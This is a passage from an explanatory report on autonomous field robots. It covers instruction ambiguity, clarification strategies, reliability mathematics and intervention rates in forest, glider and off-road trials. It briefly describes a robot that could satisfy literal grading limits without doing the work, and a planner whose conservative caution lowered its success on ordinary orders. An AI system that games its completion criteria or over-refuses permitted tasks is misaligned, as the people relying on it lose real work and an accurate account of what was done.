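Over four trials, the robot left an average slope of 0.11° and a smoothness of 0.7 centimetres, well within both limits. In a live demonstration, the figures were 0.07° and 0.6 centimetres. The robot had no rocks to remove and did not compact the soil, which the team assumed was uniform and free of obstacles.

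The slope result is less impressive than it looks, because the average slope before the robot started was 0.12°. A hole near the middle of a site barely tilts a plane fitted through the whole of it, so the site passed the slope limit with its crater still unfilled. It did fail the smoothness limit, at 1.25 centimetres, but even that depends on the size of the site. The test site covered 25 square metres, and a circle 10 metres across covers 78.5. Put the same crater in an otherwise flat circle of that size, and the smoothness becomes:

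1.25 × √(25 / 78.5) ≈ 0.7 centimetres

If these two limits were the only test, a robot following them literally could declare that circle finished without moving any sand. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a measure NASA hadn't asked for, the area of ground still outside the limits. That area fell from 0.45 to 0.05 square metres on average, which is much better evidence that the robot had filled most of the crater.

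NASA also funded ASPECT, which covers the rocks and the compacting as well. Dreyer and colleagues equipped a rover with a grader for rocks and soil, a compactor and software that plans its tasks. They tested it in a bed of imitation lunar soil of more than 100 square metres, first on separate tasks and then on an area 10 metres across. The key metrics they list are power, time and energy. These matter a great deal on the Moon, but they don't show whether the finished ground met NASA's limits.

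Adding more limits would help but would still miss some problems. The average density can be acceptable even when the ground under one leg of a lander is soft. Surface heights don't show a boulder just below the surface, and a requirement about the circle doesn't cover a ring of rocks dumped just outside it. Engineers can add a requirement for each of these problems once somebody has thought of it. That effort makes sense for landing pads or cable trenches, where the same job is repeated often, but few farmers would write a page of tolerances for a job that takes one morning.

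### Working out what the person meant

Software can instead infer the missing conditions. Language grounding is the term for connecting words to the objects, places and actions they refer to. This is difficult partly because people switch between levels of detail. In 2017 Dilip Arumugam, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues gave the example of a forklift driver, who might be told to do a whole task ("grab a pallet") and then one small movement ("tilt back a little bit"). Their software interpreted commands more accurately by estimating how abstract a command was at the same time as what it meant.

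Large language models help because they contain a lot of general knowledge about why people ask for things. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) describes a robot that responds to "I'm thirsty" by looking for cups or drinks. The robot produced a correct plan more than 80% of the time. Similar reasoning might let a field robot infer from "I'm ploughing tomorrow" that buried stones matter.

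Language models can already direct construction machinery when the orders are clear. *Coordinated Control of Multiple Construction Machines Using LLM-Generated Behavior Trees* (Tsutsumi, Itsuka and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 written orders for a simulated excavator and up to two dump trucks. The model turned each order into a list of actions, with conditions such as "wait until the excavator is back in its starting position", and then turned the list into a program for each machine. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each succeeded on all 15 orders for a single machine and on 14 of the 15 for several machines working together. Claude's one failure came from a job so long that the programs exceeded the model's output limit.

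A smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, handled 14 of the single-machine orders correctly but only one of the cooperative ones. It had trouble identifying which machine had to wait for which. On a real site, a missing wait condition could send a truck under a swinging bucket.

These success rates include some human help, since a person could correct the model once at each of the two stages. Without corrections, gpt-oss-120b dropped from 93% to 40% on the single-machine orders. Tsutsumi and colleagues give no uncorrected figures for the two stronger models, so it is hard to tell how much they relied on the corrections. The team also had a real excavator and dump truck successfully carry out one order, "Excavate the soil once and transport it to the dumping site."

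That instruction leaves little to infer, because it specifies how many times to dig and where the soil goes, and the system's database already held details such as the routes. The models chose from a short list of skills, including digging, levelling and dumping. The experiment is good evidence that they can put the steps in order and coordinate machines, but it hardly tests whether they would notice a boundary stone.

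A machine can also receive a perfectly clear instruction and ignore it. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation*, trained a simulated excavator to imitate people using joysticks. The instruction was a marked patch on the camera image, showing where to dig next. They compared three versions on clearing a pile of sand:

| What the software learned from | Share of the pile removed |
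|---|---|
| Demonstrations with no marked patch | 15.7% |
| Demonstrations with one marked patch per scene | 27.4% |
| Demonstrations with different marked patches in the same scene | 76.8% |
| (A person with a joystick, for comparison) | 84.4% |

The version in the second row could see the mark but made little use of it. If every training scene has only one marked patch, software can learn where to dig from the look of the pile without learning what the mark means. Training it on the same pile with different marks prevents this. The ranking was the same in a simpler test where a robot arm had to pick up one of four blocks, with success rates of 4%, 63% and 96%.

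In tests of single scoops, the first version delivered an average of 418 kilograms, slightly more than the best version's 405, but it had no way to determine where the next scoop should go. The results come from a simulation with one type of sand, so the percentages may not carry over to a real site. The training problem could still affect any machine that learns from demonstrations.

Interpreting the order correctly at the start isn't enough either, because people and robots can lose common ground during the work. Common ground is the shared understanding that lets people communicate without spelling everything out. Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen studied it over two years in a project where scientists in Pittsburgh worked remotely with a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert. When the rover had little autonomy, the scientists struggled mainly because they knew too little about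 its surroundings. When it made more decisions itself, they had more trouble understanding why it had acted as it did.

The same could happen on the farm. A farmer who returns at noon and finds a large stone still in place may not know whether the robot missed it, took it for a boundary marker or planned to come back with an empty trailer. If the farmer guesses wrong, the next instruction will be wrong as well. Greater autonomy can therefore change what misunderstandings are about, as well as how common they are. They may concern the robot's reasons rather than its surroundings, and a better camera won't help with that.

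### When should the robot ask?

The obvious remedy is for the robot to ask for clarification, but it can do so only if it detects the ambiguity. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and often produced something drastically different from what the person wanted. When the system asked targeted questions first, its results were more consistent and closer to what users intended. These results come from image generation, and the system has not yet been tested on robots at work. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) tested a robot on 11 real-world tasks, and a version that resolved ambiguity through dialogue clearly outperformed existing systems.

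*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* describes KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person. A language model proposes several possible actions, and a statistical test removes the implausible ones. The robot carries out the remaining action if there is only one, and asks if there are several.

The test, known as conformal prediction, uses past cases to decide what counts as implausible. Suppose the developers have 99 old instructions for which they know the right action. For each one they calculate a score:

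score = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right action)

They then sort the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the right action among the robot's options at least 90% of the time, they take the score at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, the 90th. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.2.

The robot comes to a squarish stone at the edge of the field. The model assigns 0.70 to "remove it" and 0.25 to "leave it, it's a boundary marker". Both scores are above the 0.2 threshold, so the robot asks which to do. If the scores had been 0.95 and 0.05, only removal would have passed the threshold, and the robot would have dug out the stone without asking.

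The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's confidence figures are poor, in which case the robot asks more often. But it only applies if new instructions resemble those used for calibration, and a robot calibrated on flat pasture in spring may be working in an orchard by autumn. A worse problem for literal execution is that the model's list may not include the possibility of a boundary marker. "Remove it" may then be the only option left, and the robot goes ahead without asking. The test only handles uncertainty that the model's confidence figures show, so it may miss the most damaging misreadings.

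A robot can sometimes resolve an ambiguous instruction by looking again. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), the robot moves to get new views of the scene and uses what it finds to choose a target or ask a better question. A field robot could drive around a stone to look for an inscription, or scrape away some soil to see how deep the stone goes.

If the robot still has to ask which object is meant, the wording of its question matters. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) points out that the question that in theory narrows down the options best may be hard for a person to answer, and that a wrong or hesitant answer leads to more questions. Their system asks about a visible feature that separates the candidates and is easy for people to judge, and repeats this until one object remains. An operator in a tractor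 cab can answer "Do you mean the white one?" more easily than a question about which stone is 40 centimetres wide.

Caution can also make a robot less useful. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) tested a planner for robot navigation that can ask for clarification or refuse an order. On orders that the robot could simply have carried out, it planned 91% of the single-step ones correctly, against 100% for the best competitor, and 43% of the multi-step ones, against 80%. Its developers attribute the gap to its conservative strategy. That is plausible, but a planning score can't distinguish a needless question from a bad plan. The difference matters to a farmer because a bad plan could destroy a fence, while a needless question takes only a minute to answer.

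### Understanding the order and doing the work

A robot may fail to clear a field for reasons other than the instruction it was given. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) tested a walking excavator like HEAP on a task that left almost nothing to interpret. A person selected five pixels on the target rock in the camera image, and the software then had to scoop up the rock with an ordinary digging bucket. It succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts (70%), while an operator with about 300 hours of experience succeeded in 33 (83%). With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

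Soil and rock size made a big difference:

| Rock and soil | Software | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Small rock, soft soil | 90% | 90% |
| Large rock, soft soil | 80% | 90% |
| Small rock, hard soil | 50% | 80% |
| Large rock, hard soil | 60% | 70% |

Most of the failures were perception problems. The sensors were mounted on the cabin, so the bucket could hide a small rock just before contact. The software then lost track of the rock, while the operator remembered where it was. With partly buried rocks, the laser scanner detected only the part above ground. Other failures were mechanical: rocks slid along hard ground instead of into the bucket, or fell out of a bucket already full of soil. In simulation, where many of these problems were absent, the same software had averaged 94%.

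The experiment counted a rock as a success once it was in the bucket and off the ground. Each attempt had one target, and the experiment didn't cover where to put the rock or what to do with the hole. Clearing a real field would also require all the decisions already made by the person who selected the five pixels.

Indoor tests show a similar gap between planning and execution. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a service robot produced valid plans for all ten spoken-style household orders it received but completed only six. Its errors included failing to recognise a person who stayed in view and drifting from the position its plan assumed. *ODYSSEY* (2025) tested a four-legged robot on six indoor and two outdoor tasks, and found that language errors were more of a problem indoors and navigation more of a problem outdoors. The robot also tended to lose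 its balance when handling objects on slopes and uneven ground.

These experiments may understate how much of a problem understanding instructions is outdoors, because they mostly used clear orders. None of the excavator experiments scored a machine on an order as vague as "clear the rocks". Misunderstandings are also more likely than failed actions to go undetected. A robot can check whether there is a rock in its bucket, so it can detect a failed scoop and try again. If it digs up a boundary stone that should have stayed in place, the bucket is full and the same check detects no error.

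For the same reason, better digging doesn't make up for poor understanding. Suppose a field contains ten boundary stones and the robot treats them as ordinary rocks. At a success rate of 70%, it pulls out about seven of them. If its developers raise the success rate to 95%, it pulls out nine or ten.

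## How fast does the chance of failure grow as a robot works longer alone?

A robot clearing a field must successfully pick up hundreds of rocks, and if it works alone, nobody corrects its mistakes. How fast its chance of failure grows depends mainly on how often it fails at each step and whether it detects those failures.

### When every step has to succeed

Take a job with n steps, where each step succeeds with probability p and no step affects the others. The chance that they all succeed is p multiplied by itself n times:

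P(all n steps succeed) = pⁿ

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook for engineers, gives the same rule for machine parts. If a machine needs all its parts to work and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities.

| Chance that each step succeeds | All of 100 steps succeed | All of 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

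Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing a job without a failure falls below one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps, so cutting the failure rate per step to a tenth allows a job about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of language models on long tasks, concludes from this relationship that once steps are fairly reliable, small improvements greatly extend the length of tasks a system can finish.

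The formula applies only to jobs that a single bad step ruins, such as laying a cable that has to be unbroken. A robot that plants 99% of its seeds correctly will almost never plant 1,000 without a mistake, but it will leave only about ten gaps, which a farmer can accept. The share of gaps stays at about 1% however large the field is.

Real steps also affect each other. The best evidence comes from AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, because researchers can run them far more often than an excavator. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of requests to online services, GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately. At that rate, the formula gives about a 35% chance of completing a chain of 20, but GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of these chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate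 result in a chain.

Earlier steps can also make later ones harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) reports that coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and it is reasonable to treat it the same way for field robots.

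### Retrying a failed step

A robot that notices a failed step can often try again. If it detects a share d of its failures and gets one retry each time, with the same chance of success as before, each step succeeds with probability:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × d × p

The first term covers steps that succeed at once, and the second covers steps that fail, get noticed and then succeed. With p at 99%, detection makes an enormous difference:

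| Share of failures the robot detects | All of 100 steps succeed | All of 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 34% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

More retries hardly help the robot in the middle row, because about one step in 1,000 ends in an error it doesn't detect, and it doesn't retry steps it has logged as done. The value of d is zero when the robot digs up a boundary stone by mistake.

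An undetected error can also spoil later steps. If an excavator's estimate of its position drifts, every scoop after that may be in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a process that can be clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean process has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If errors can be caught and corrected before the process fails, giving a contaminated process a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

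The retry formula overestimates success if the cause of the first failure is still there. Grütter and colleagues tested a boulder-digging excavator that succeeded in 70% of attempts. At that rate, three independent tries per rock would get 97% of the rocks. But the success rate varied with the rock and the soil. The chance of success within three tries, calculated separately for each of the four combinations of rock and soil, averages 95% but is only 87.5% for small rocks in hard soil, where half of the single attempts failed. These figures still don't account for differences between rocks of the same kind.

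Software agents have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of the drop may be because harder edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

### Working continuously

Driving and digging don't divide neatly into steps, so engineers divide the time instead. Suppose a robot needs help once every 8 hours on average, and is equally likely to need it at any moment. Its chance of getting through any one hour is roughly 7/8, so its chance of getting through an 8-hour shift is about (7/8)⁸, or 34%. One-minute slices give a more accurate answer, (479/480)⁴⁸⁰, or 36.7%. As the slices get shorter, the result settles at:

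R(t) = exp(−t/m)

Under the exponential model, the chance of working for time t without help is R(t) = exp(−t/m), where m is the mean time between interventions and exp(−x) means 1 divided by 2.718 to the power x. When t equals m, this chance is 1/2.718, or about 37%. A robot with a mean of 8 hours finishes an 8-hour shift without help about 37% of the time. Half of its runs end within about 5.5 hours, but a few very long runs raise the mean to 8.

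Treating the thresholds of the field-robot scale as means gives these results:

| Level | Mean time between interventions | Chance of an 8-hour shift without help | Longest stretch with a 90% chance of no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | Practically zero | 32 seconds |
| 2 | 1 hour | 0.03% | 6 minutes |
| 3 | 8 hours | 37% | 51 minutes |
| 4 | 3 days | 89% | 7.6 hours |

The thresholds may not be means, however. No-Till Farmer describes Level 3 as allowing "up to 8 hours" between interventions, which a buyer could take to mean that the robot will usually last a shift. To last 8 hours nine times out of ten, the robot would need a mean of 76 hours between interventions, which is longer than the Level 4 threshold.

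Going from 5 minutes to 3 days is an 864-fold improvement. If each round of development removed the causes of half the remaining interventions, it would take almost ten rounds.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much reliability falls when greater autonomy means more time working alone. A robot that needs help every 8 hours on average has a 2% chance of needing it within 10 minutes and a 78% chance of needing it during a 12-hour night.

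### How long does the robot wait for help?

A stoppage that lasts two minutes is a nuisance, but one that lasts all night can cost half the work. If nobody can restart the robot in the last example, it works for an average of only 6.2 of the 12 hours. Engineers measure this kind of loss with availability, the share of time that a machine is able to work:

availability = m / (m + r)

Here r is the average time from when the robot stops until it is working again, including any wait for help to arrive. If m is 8 hours, availability is 98% when r is 10 minutes, 80% when r is 2 hours and 25% when r is a day. Halving r improves availability as much as doubling m, and it may be much cheaper to station a mechanic nearby than to halve the number of failures.

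*Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) reports failure data collected on 13 robots over two years. The robots averaged 8 hours between failures but were available less than half the time, so the average repair must have taken longer than the average working period.

*ADAPT* (2025), an autonomous forklift for building sites, needed help 25 times in 303 minutes of autonomous work, or about once every 12 minutes. People spent only 13 minutes controlling it manually, so it was available about 96% of the time. It needed help roughly 40 times as often as the older robots failed, but lost a far smaller share of its time. The comparison is loose because most of its interventions were not breakdowns. If the same forklift worked at a remote quarry and each rescuer took half an hour to arrive, it would be available only 28% of the time.

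Remote control can avoid the journey, as long as the radio works. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a team of underground robots whose supervisor took over remotely five times in an hour, for an average of 217 seconds each time. One of these attempts failed because the connection kept dropping.

Even occasional failures like this substantially reduce availability. The trench-digging excavator needs a three-minute remote rescue after each hour of work, so it is available 95% of the time. If one rescue in ten instead requires a two-hour visit, the average stoppage rises to about 15 minutes and availability falls to 80%.

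Sometimes a failed robot can't be rescued. In *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014) studied gliders, which are ocean robots that travel for months by changing their buoyancy and gliding on wings. Operators lost ten gliders during the missions surveyed, five of them in Arctic or Antarctic waters, where an emergency recovery was unlikely.

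### When the rate is not constant

Gliders also offer a check on the exponential formula, because they work alone for so long. Brito and colleagues gathered records of 205 missions by 12 European laboratories, 63 of which ended early because of technical problems. They estimated the chance of lasting a given time directly from the records, without assuming a constant rate. The same records give total days at sea and numbers of early endings, from which m and the formula's prediction follow:

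| Type of glider | Early endings | Days at sea | Mission length | Formula's prediction | Estimate from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 16 | 960 | 30 days | 61% | 59% |
| Deep | 47 | 4,793 | 90 days | 41% | About 50% |

The formula's prediction is very close for shallow gliders. Deep gliders lasted better than it predicts, as they would if their failures tended to come early. With only 47 failures, though, chance could explain some of the gap.

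One group of operators, who had developed their own gliders, got much better results. Rudnick, Davis and Sherman (2016), in *Spray Underwater Glider Operations*, reported 49 critical problems in 28,091 days, or one every 573 days. The deep gliders in the European survey had one mission end early every 102 days. The Spray team credit their detailed knowledge of the machine. But the real difference is hard to judge, because they left out missions shorter than five days, which would hide early failures, and a critical problem did not always end a mission.

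Failures on land often cluster in bad ground, much as the interventions that Mattamala and colleagues recorded in the forest were bunched together. A robot might work one 8-hour shift on each of ten sites, needing help every 40 hours on average at nine of them and every hour at the tenth, a bog. Over all ten shifts it would average about 8.2 hours between interventions, so the formula would predict that it finishes 38% of its shifts without help. It would actually finish about 74% of them without help, but almost never the one on the bog.

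Mixing sites can also make a robot appear to improve during a shift, even when its intervention rate at each site is constant. At the start, the rate across the ten sites is about 0.12 interventions per hour. Among shifts with no interventions in the first four hours, the rate is then only 0.03 per hour, because nearly all of those shifts are on good ground. Someone looking at the combined log might wrongly conclude that the robot needs time to settle in.

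Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent's failure rate changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, but later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves behind that conclusion can't establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five leading models, they gave evidence against a falling rate, but in a newer dataset the answer depended on how researchers had obtained the task lengths. A field team could likewise send its robot over the same plot several times before concluding that its failure rate changes with time.

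Wear changes the rate even on a single site. According to NIST, most products have a high failure rate for the first weeks or months, then a long period at a roughly constant rate, and finally a rising rate as parts wear out. Engineers often describe wear with the Weibull formula:

R(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the timescale, and k sets how the failure rate changes with age. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to the exponential one. If k is above 1, the rate rises with age. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump with k = 1.5 and s = 8,000 hours, in a car that runs 800 hours a year. About 30% of these pumps fail in the first five years. By the same formula, 48% of the survivors fail in the next five. A test on new pumps would therefore underestimate how often old ones fail. Seasons matter too, as the summer undergrowth at Wytham Woods showed.

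Shared causes of failure matter most when operators rely on spare machines. If each deep glider has a 50% chance of lasting 90 days, sending three gives an 87.5% chance that at least one lasts, provided they fail independently. A software bug that stops all three at once would remove most of the benefit.

### How much testing does a claim need?

A robot that works for T hours without an intervention may be very good, or it may have been lucky. To allow for luck, engineers look for the worst robot that could plausibly have done this, usually meaning one with a 5% chance of a clean run:

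exp(−T/m) = 0.05, so T/m ≈ 3

If a robot works for T hours without an intervention, we can be 95% confident that it needs help at most 3/T times an hour on average, so its mean time between interventions is at least T/3 hours. Showing that the mean is at least 3 days takes 3 × 72 = 216 hours without an intervention, or nine days of continuous work. Meeting the 8-hour threshold takes 24 hours without an intervention.

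A robot that only just meets the 3-day claim has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 216 hours without an intervention. To pass nine times out of ten, a robot would need a true mean of about 85 days between interventions. A longer test that allows some interventions is more practical. Supporting the 3-day claim would then take about 342 hours if the robot needs help once, or 453 hours if it needs help twice. Testers have to choose the length in advance so that they can't stop as soon as the results look good.

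Individual steps need a lot of testing as well. According to the documentation for the Python library `reliability`, showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. The planting robot in *Agibot* attempted only 55 seed drops. Even if all 55 had succeeded, they would have shown no more than about 95% reliability at the same confidence level.

Testing several robots at once saves time. Nine robots that each work for 24 hours without failing provide as much evidence as one that works for 216 hours, if their failure rate is constant and they don't share a cause of failure. But no robot in that test runs for longer than 24 hours, so the test would miss a filter that clogs after 40.

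The hours also have to come from representative conditions, and it is hard to guess which conditions will cause trouble. The *ADAPT* forklift needed the most interventions in sunny weather. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) warns that, without further statistical work, a test result applies only to the circumstances of that test. It adds that there is "no such thing as a single true mean time between failures", because the figure varies with the conditions, how people use the machine and the machine's history.

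A software update weakens the evidence from earlier tests because it changes the robot that was tested. Brito and colleagues refused to use reliability records from propeller-driven underwater robots to assess gliders, on the grounds that details of hardware and software matter. An update is usually a much smaller change than that. Most of the old hours still count if it only alters the colour of a button on the operator's screen, but if it replaces the obstacle detector, the old record becomes a poor guide to collisions, though it remains useful for judging the engine. A robot that receives a major update every week can never collect 216 hours on one version, because a week has only 168, but a fleet of ten could do it in about 22 hours each.

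Moving to a new site raises the same question about the surroundings. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu (2005), in *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, extended the mean time to failure to take account of operating conditions. In the simplest version of this idea, engineers measure m separately for each kind of ground and add up the expected interventions:

R = exp(−(hours on firm ground / m on firm ground + hours on bog / m on bog))

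For the robot that needs help on average every 40 hours on firm ground and every hour on bog, the chance of finishing a shift of seven hours on firm ground and one on bog without help is exp(−(7/40 + 1/1)), or 31%. The team can apply earlier test results to a new site only if the robot has been tested on every kind of ground there. If it has never driven on bog, the team can't use its hours on firm ground to estimate how often it will need help on bog.

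## How often do robots in the field need human help?

The forest study by Mattamala and colleagues gives the time, distance and number of interventions for each of its 16 missions, so readers can work out how often the robot needed help and where. On each mission, one operator marked the survey area on a laptop, and the software planned a back-and-forth path to cover it. The robot found its own way between waypoints and could replace any it couldn't reach. The safety operator stepped in to prevent collisions or get the robot out of dead ends.

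The missions included 67 interventions over about 170 minutes and 4.1 kilometres of walking, or one every 2.5 minutes or 62 metres. Because most were brief, the robot was still autonomous for over 80% of the distance and about 90% of the time.

### Where the forest robot needed help

| Place and date | Ground | Minutes | Interventions | Minutes per intervention | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
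| Evo, Finland, May 2023 | Conifers, mostly flat, some bog | 68 | 26 | 2.6 | 67 |
| Wytham Woods, UK, October 2023 | 12° slope, little undergrowth | 7 | 2 | 3.6 | 108 |
| Forest of Dean, UK, February 2024 | Flat oak plantation in winter | 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 83 |
| Wytham Woods, UK, June 2024 | Undergrowth about 50 cm tall | 37 | 23 | 1.6 | 33 |
| Stein am Rhein, Switzerland, July 2024 | 7° slope, less undergrowth than nearby | 36 | 8 | 4.5 | 91 |

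These averages divide the whole time and distance by the number of interventions, so they include the stretches when a person was driving.

The robot needed help most often in Wytham Woods in June, 30 times per kilometre compared with 13 on all the other plots combined. It stands only about 60 centimetres high, so it had a poor view over plants that were nearly as tall. Its map of the nearby ground was 4 metres square, too small to show that a gap between two bushes leads nowhere. For this campaign the team switched to a "blind" walking controller, which doesn't use the terrain map to place the feet, because it coped better with dense plants.

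Summer alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Swiss missions took place in July and had the longest average time between interventions. But the team had chosen that plot carefully. Much of the surrounding forest was too overgrown for the robot and hard even for people to walk through. The intervention record covers only terrain the team thought the robot might manage. In one overgrown area, the robot tripped and fell while a person was driving it by remote control, but this isn't counted among the 67 interventions because it happened outside the autonomous missions.

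The interventions were also spread unevenly across missions. Under the exponential model, with an average of one intervention every 2.5 minutes, a mission of seven or eight minutes has about a 5% chance of having none. At that rate, the expected number of missions without an intervention is less than one out of 16, but there were three. In Switzerland, the first mission had seven interventions in 14 minutes, while the next three, on a smaller patch of the same forest, had one in 22 minutes combined.

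Most interventions came when the robot couldn't find a path or kept choosing new waypoints without making progress. The count of seven interventions in the Finnish bog understates the difficulty there, because some were long, and a person was in control for about four of the 14 minutes before the team gave up. The problems were concentrated in a few kinds of place, so solving them there would remove a large share of the interventions. Mattamala and colleagues recommend working on dense undergrowth first.

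It is harder to tell whether the robot got better over the 14 months, because the sensors, the position-estimation software and the seasons all changed between campaigns. The team accepts that this makes it difficult to claim specific progress.

### Breakdowns twenty years earlier

Mattamala and colleagues considered ANYmal's hardware mature enough for mud, branches and grass, though they would have liked longer legs and different feet. Hardware was a much bigger problem in the early 2000s. In Carlson and Murphy's two-year record, the vehicle itself caused 42% of the field robots' failures and the control system caused 29%.

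The same group added newer data and sorted the failures into types in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004). *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies and 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle, including the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center.

Carlson examined 44 of these failures, taken from 13 studies. Common problems included unstable control systems, and robot bodies and tools designed and tested for a narrow range of conditions. Radios had too little bandwidth, and too little range in cities. People also caused failures, more often through slips (carrying out a correct plan wrongly, such as by pressing the wrong button) than through mistakes (choosing a wrong plan). In one of the studies, 94% of the failures stopped the robot's task until someone repaired the robot.

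Carlson and Murphy's two-year record shows an average of 8 hours between failures, almost 200 times as long as the forest robot's 2.5 minutes between interventions. The two figures count different events, so the gap doesn't measure a change in reliability. Many of the failures needed a repair, whereas a forest intervention might be a nudge around a bush. Many of the older robots also depended on a radio link to a human operator, who would have steered around the bush without anyone recording it. The failures of these older robots still show that low autonomy doesn't make a machine reliable.

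Robots also need people to repair them, and intervention counts leave this work out. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found that unmanned systems of the time needed many more technicians for repairs and maintenance than crewed ones. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself over rough ground at 6 to 10 metres per second. After repeated outings, its developers concluded that reliability depended not only on the driving software but also on keeping the computer cool, compensating for delays, fitting good safety hardware, logging data and making repairs easy.

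### Driving off road at speed

The largest recent test of off-road driving was RACER, a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2021 until early 2026. DARPA's call for proposals, *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), explained why military vehicles had fallen behind self-driving cars. Off the road there are hundreds of kinds of obstacle, soil and plants give way under the wheels, maps are poor, and there are no lanes or traffic rules. Earlier military vehicles had averaged at most 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) on such ground.

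RACER's first phase aimed for an average of 18 km/h, with no more than one intervention every 2 kilometres. At that speed, 2 kilometres takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds.

The phase ended with a test at Fort Irwin, California, in March 2023. According to GPS Daily, a fleet of 12 vehicles made more than 55 driverless runs, covering 246 miles (396 kilometres) in 24.6 hours. The average speed was about 16 km/h, slightly below the target, though the recorded time may include stops. Nobody was on board, but Army Technology reported that a safety operator watched from a chase vehicle. At the target intervention rate, the fleet would have needed about 200 interventions over this distance, or three to four per run.

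Stuart Young, who managed the program, said that the vehicles had become faster while people had interacted with them less. If so, the driving became more demanding without requiring more human help. But this is weak evidence about autonomy and reliability, because the software was improving at the same time.

A later DARPA announcement, *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), doesn't give the intervention rate for its test in Texas, which included over 30 runs and 150 miles at up to 30 miles per hour. Neither team had seen the area or any sensor data from it, and they had no practice runs. The vehicles performed equally well at night. The announcement lists lower intervention rates as a goal for the second phase.

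DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) reports that vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in tests in autumn 2025. Soldiers also used them for long-range reconnaissance in a training exercise. How impressive this is depends on the distance, which the article doesn't give. By the rule for runs without an intervention, 6 kilometres would show with 95% confidence that the mean distance between interventions is at least 2 kilometres. Showing a mean of at least 100 kilometres would take 300 kilometres.

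Research groups with smaller robots have published counts of interventions, usually with causes. In *Topological mapping for traversability-aware long-range navigation in off-road terrain* (2024), a robot exploring two test zones needed help 25 times in 700 metres, or once every 28 metres on average. The steering software, which had learned by imitating human drivers, caused eleven of these interventions, mostly by driving the robot into small trees. Another five involved the GPS antenna, which stood more than a metre above the ground and out of the camera's view. The steering software used only the last second of video, which might no longer show a branch by the time the antenna reached it.

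That robot had an unusually hard task because it had to visit every reachable 2-metre square of ground, including awkward corners that a robot following a trail would pass by.

Better software can greatly reduce how often a robot needs help on the same ground. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) compared four navigation methods on five off-road courses. The best one uses camera images to choose which edge of the mapped area to head for. It needed 2 interventions and finished the courses in 326 seconds, while a version that didn't consider these edges needed 16 and took 504 seconds. Another method was overconfident and drove into dead ends. A version trained only on human demonstrations failed to leave the main trail when it needed to.

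The best method needed help about once every 2.7 minutes, a rate similar to the forest robot's. This estimate is based on only two interventions, so the true rate could plausibly be three times as high.

A vehicle might also need no interventions because its software is overly cautious, which makes it useless when speed matters. In *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023), a vehicle drove complex courses at 7 to 10 metres per second and needed no more than one intervention in each reported test. Its developers also counted the times it braked for a ditch that wasn't there. A vehicle crosses a real ditch safely at about 1 to 3 metres per second, so it loses a lot of time with each false alarm.

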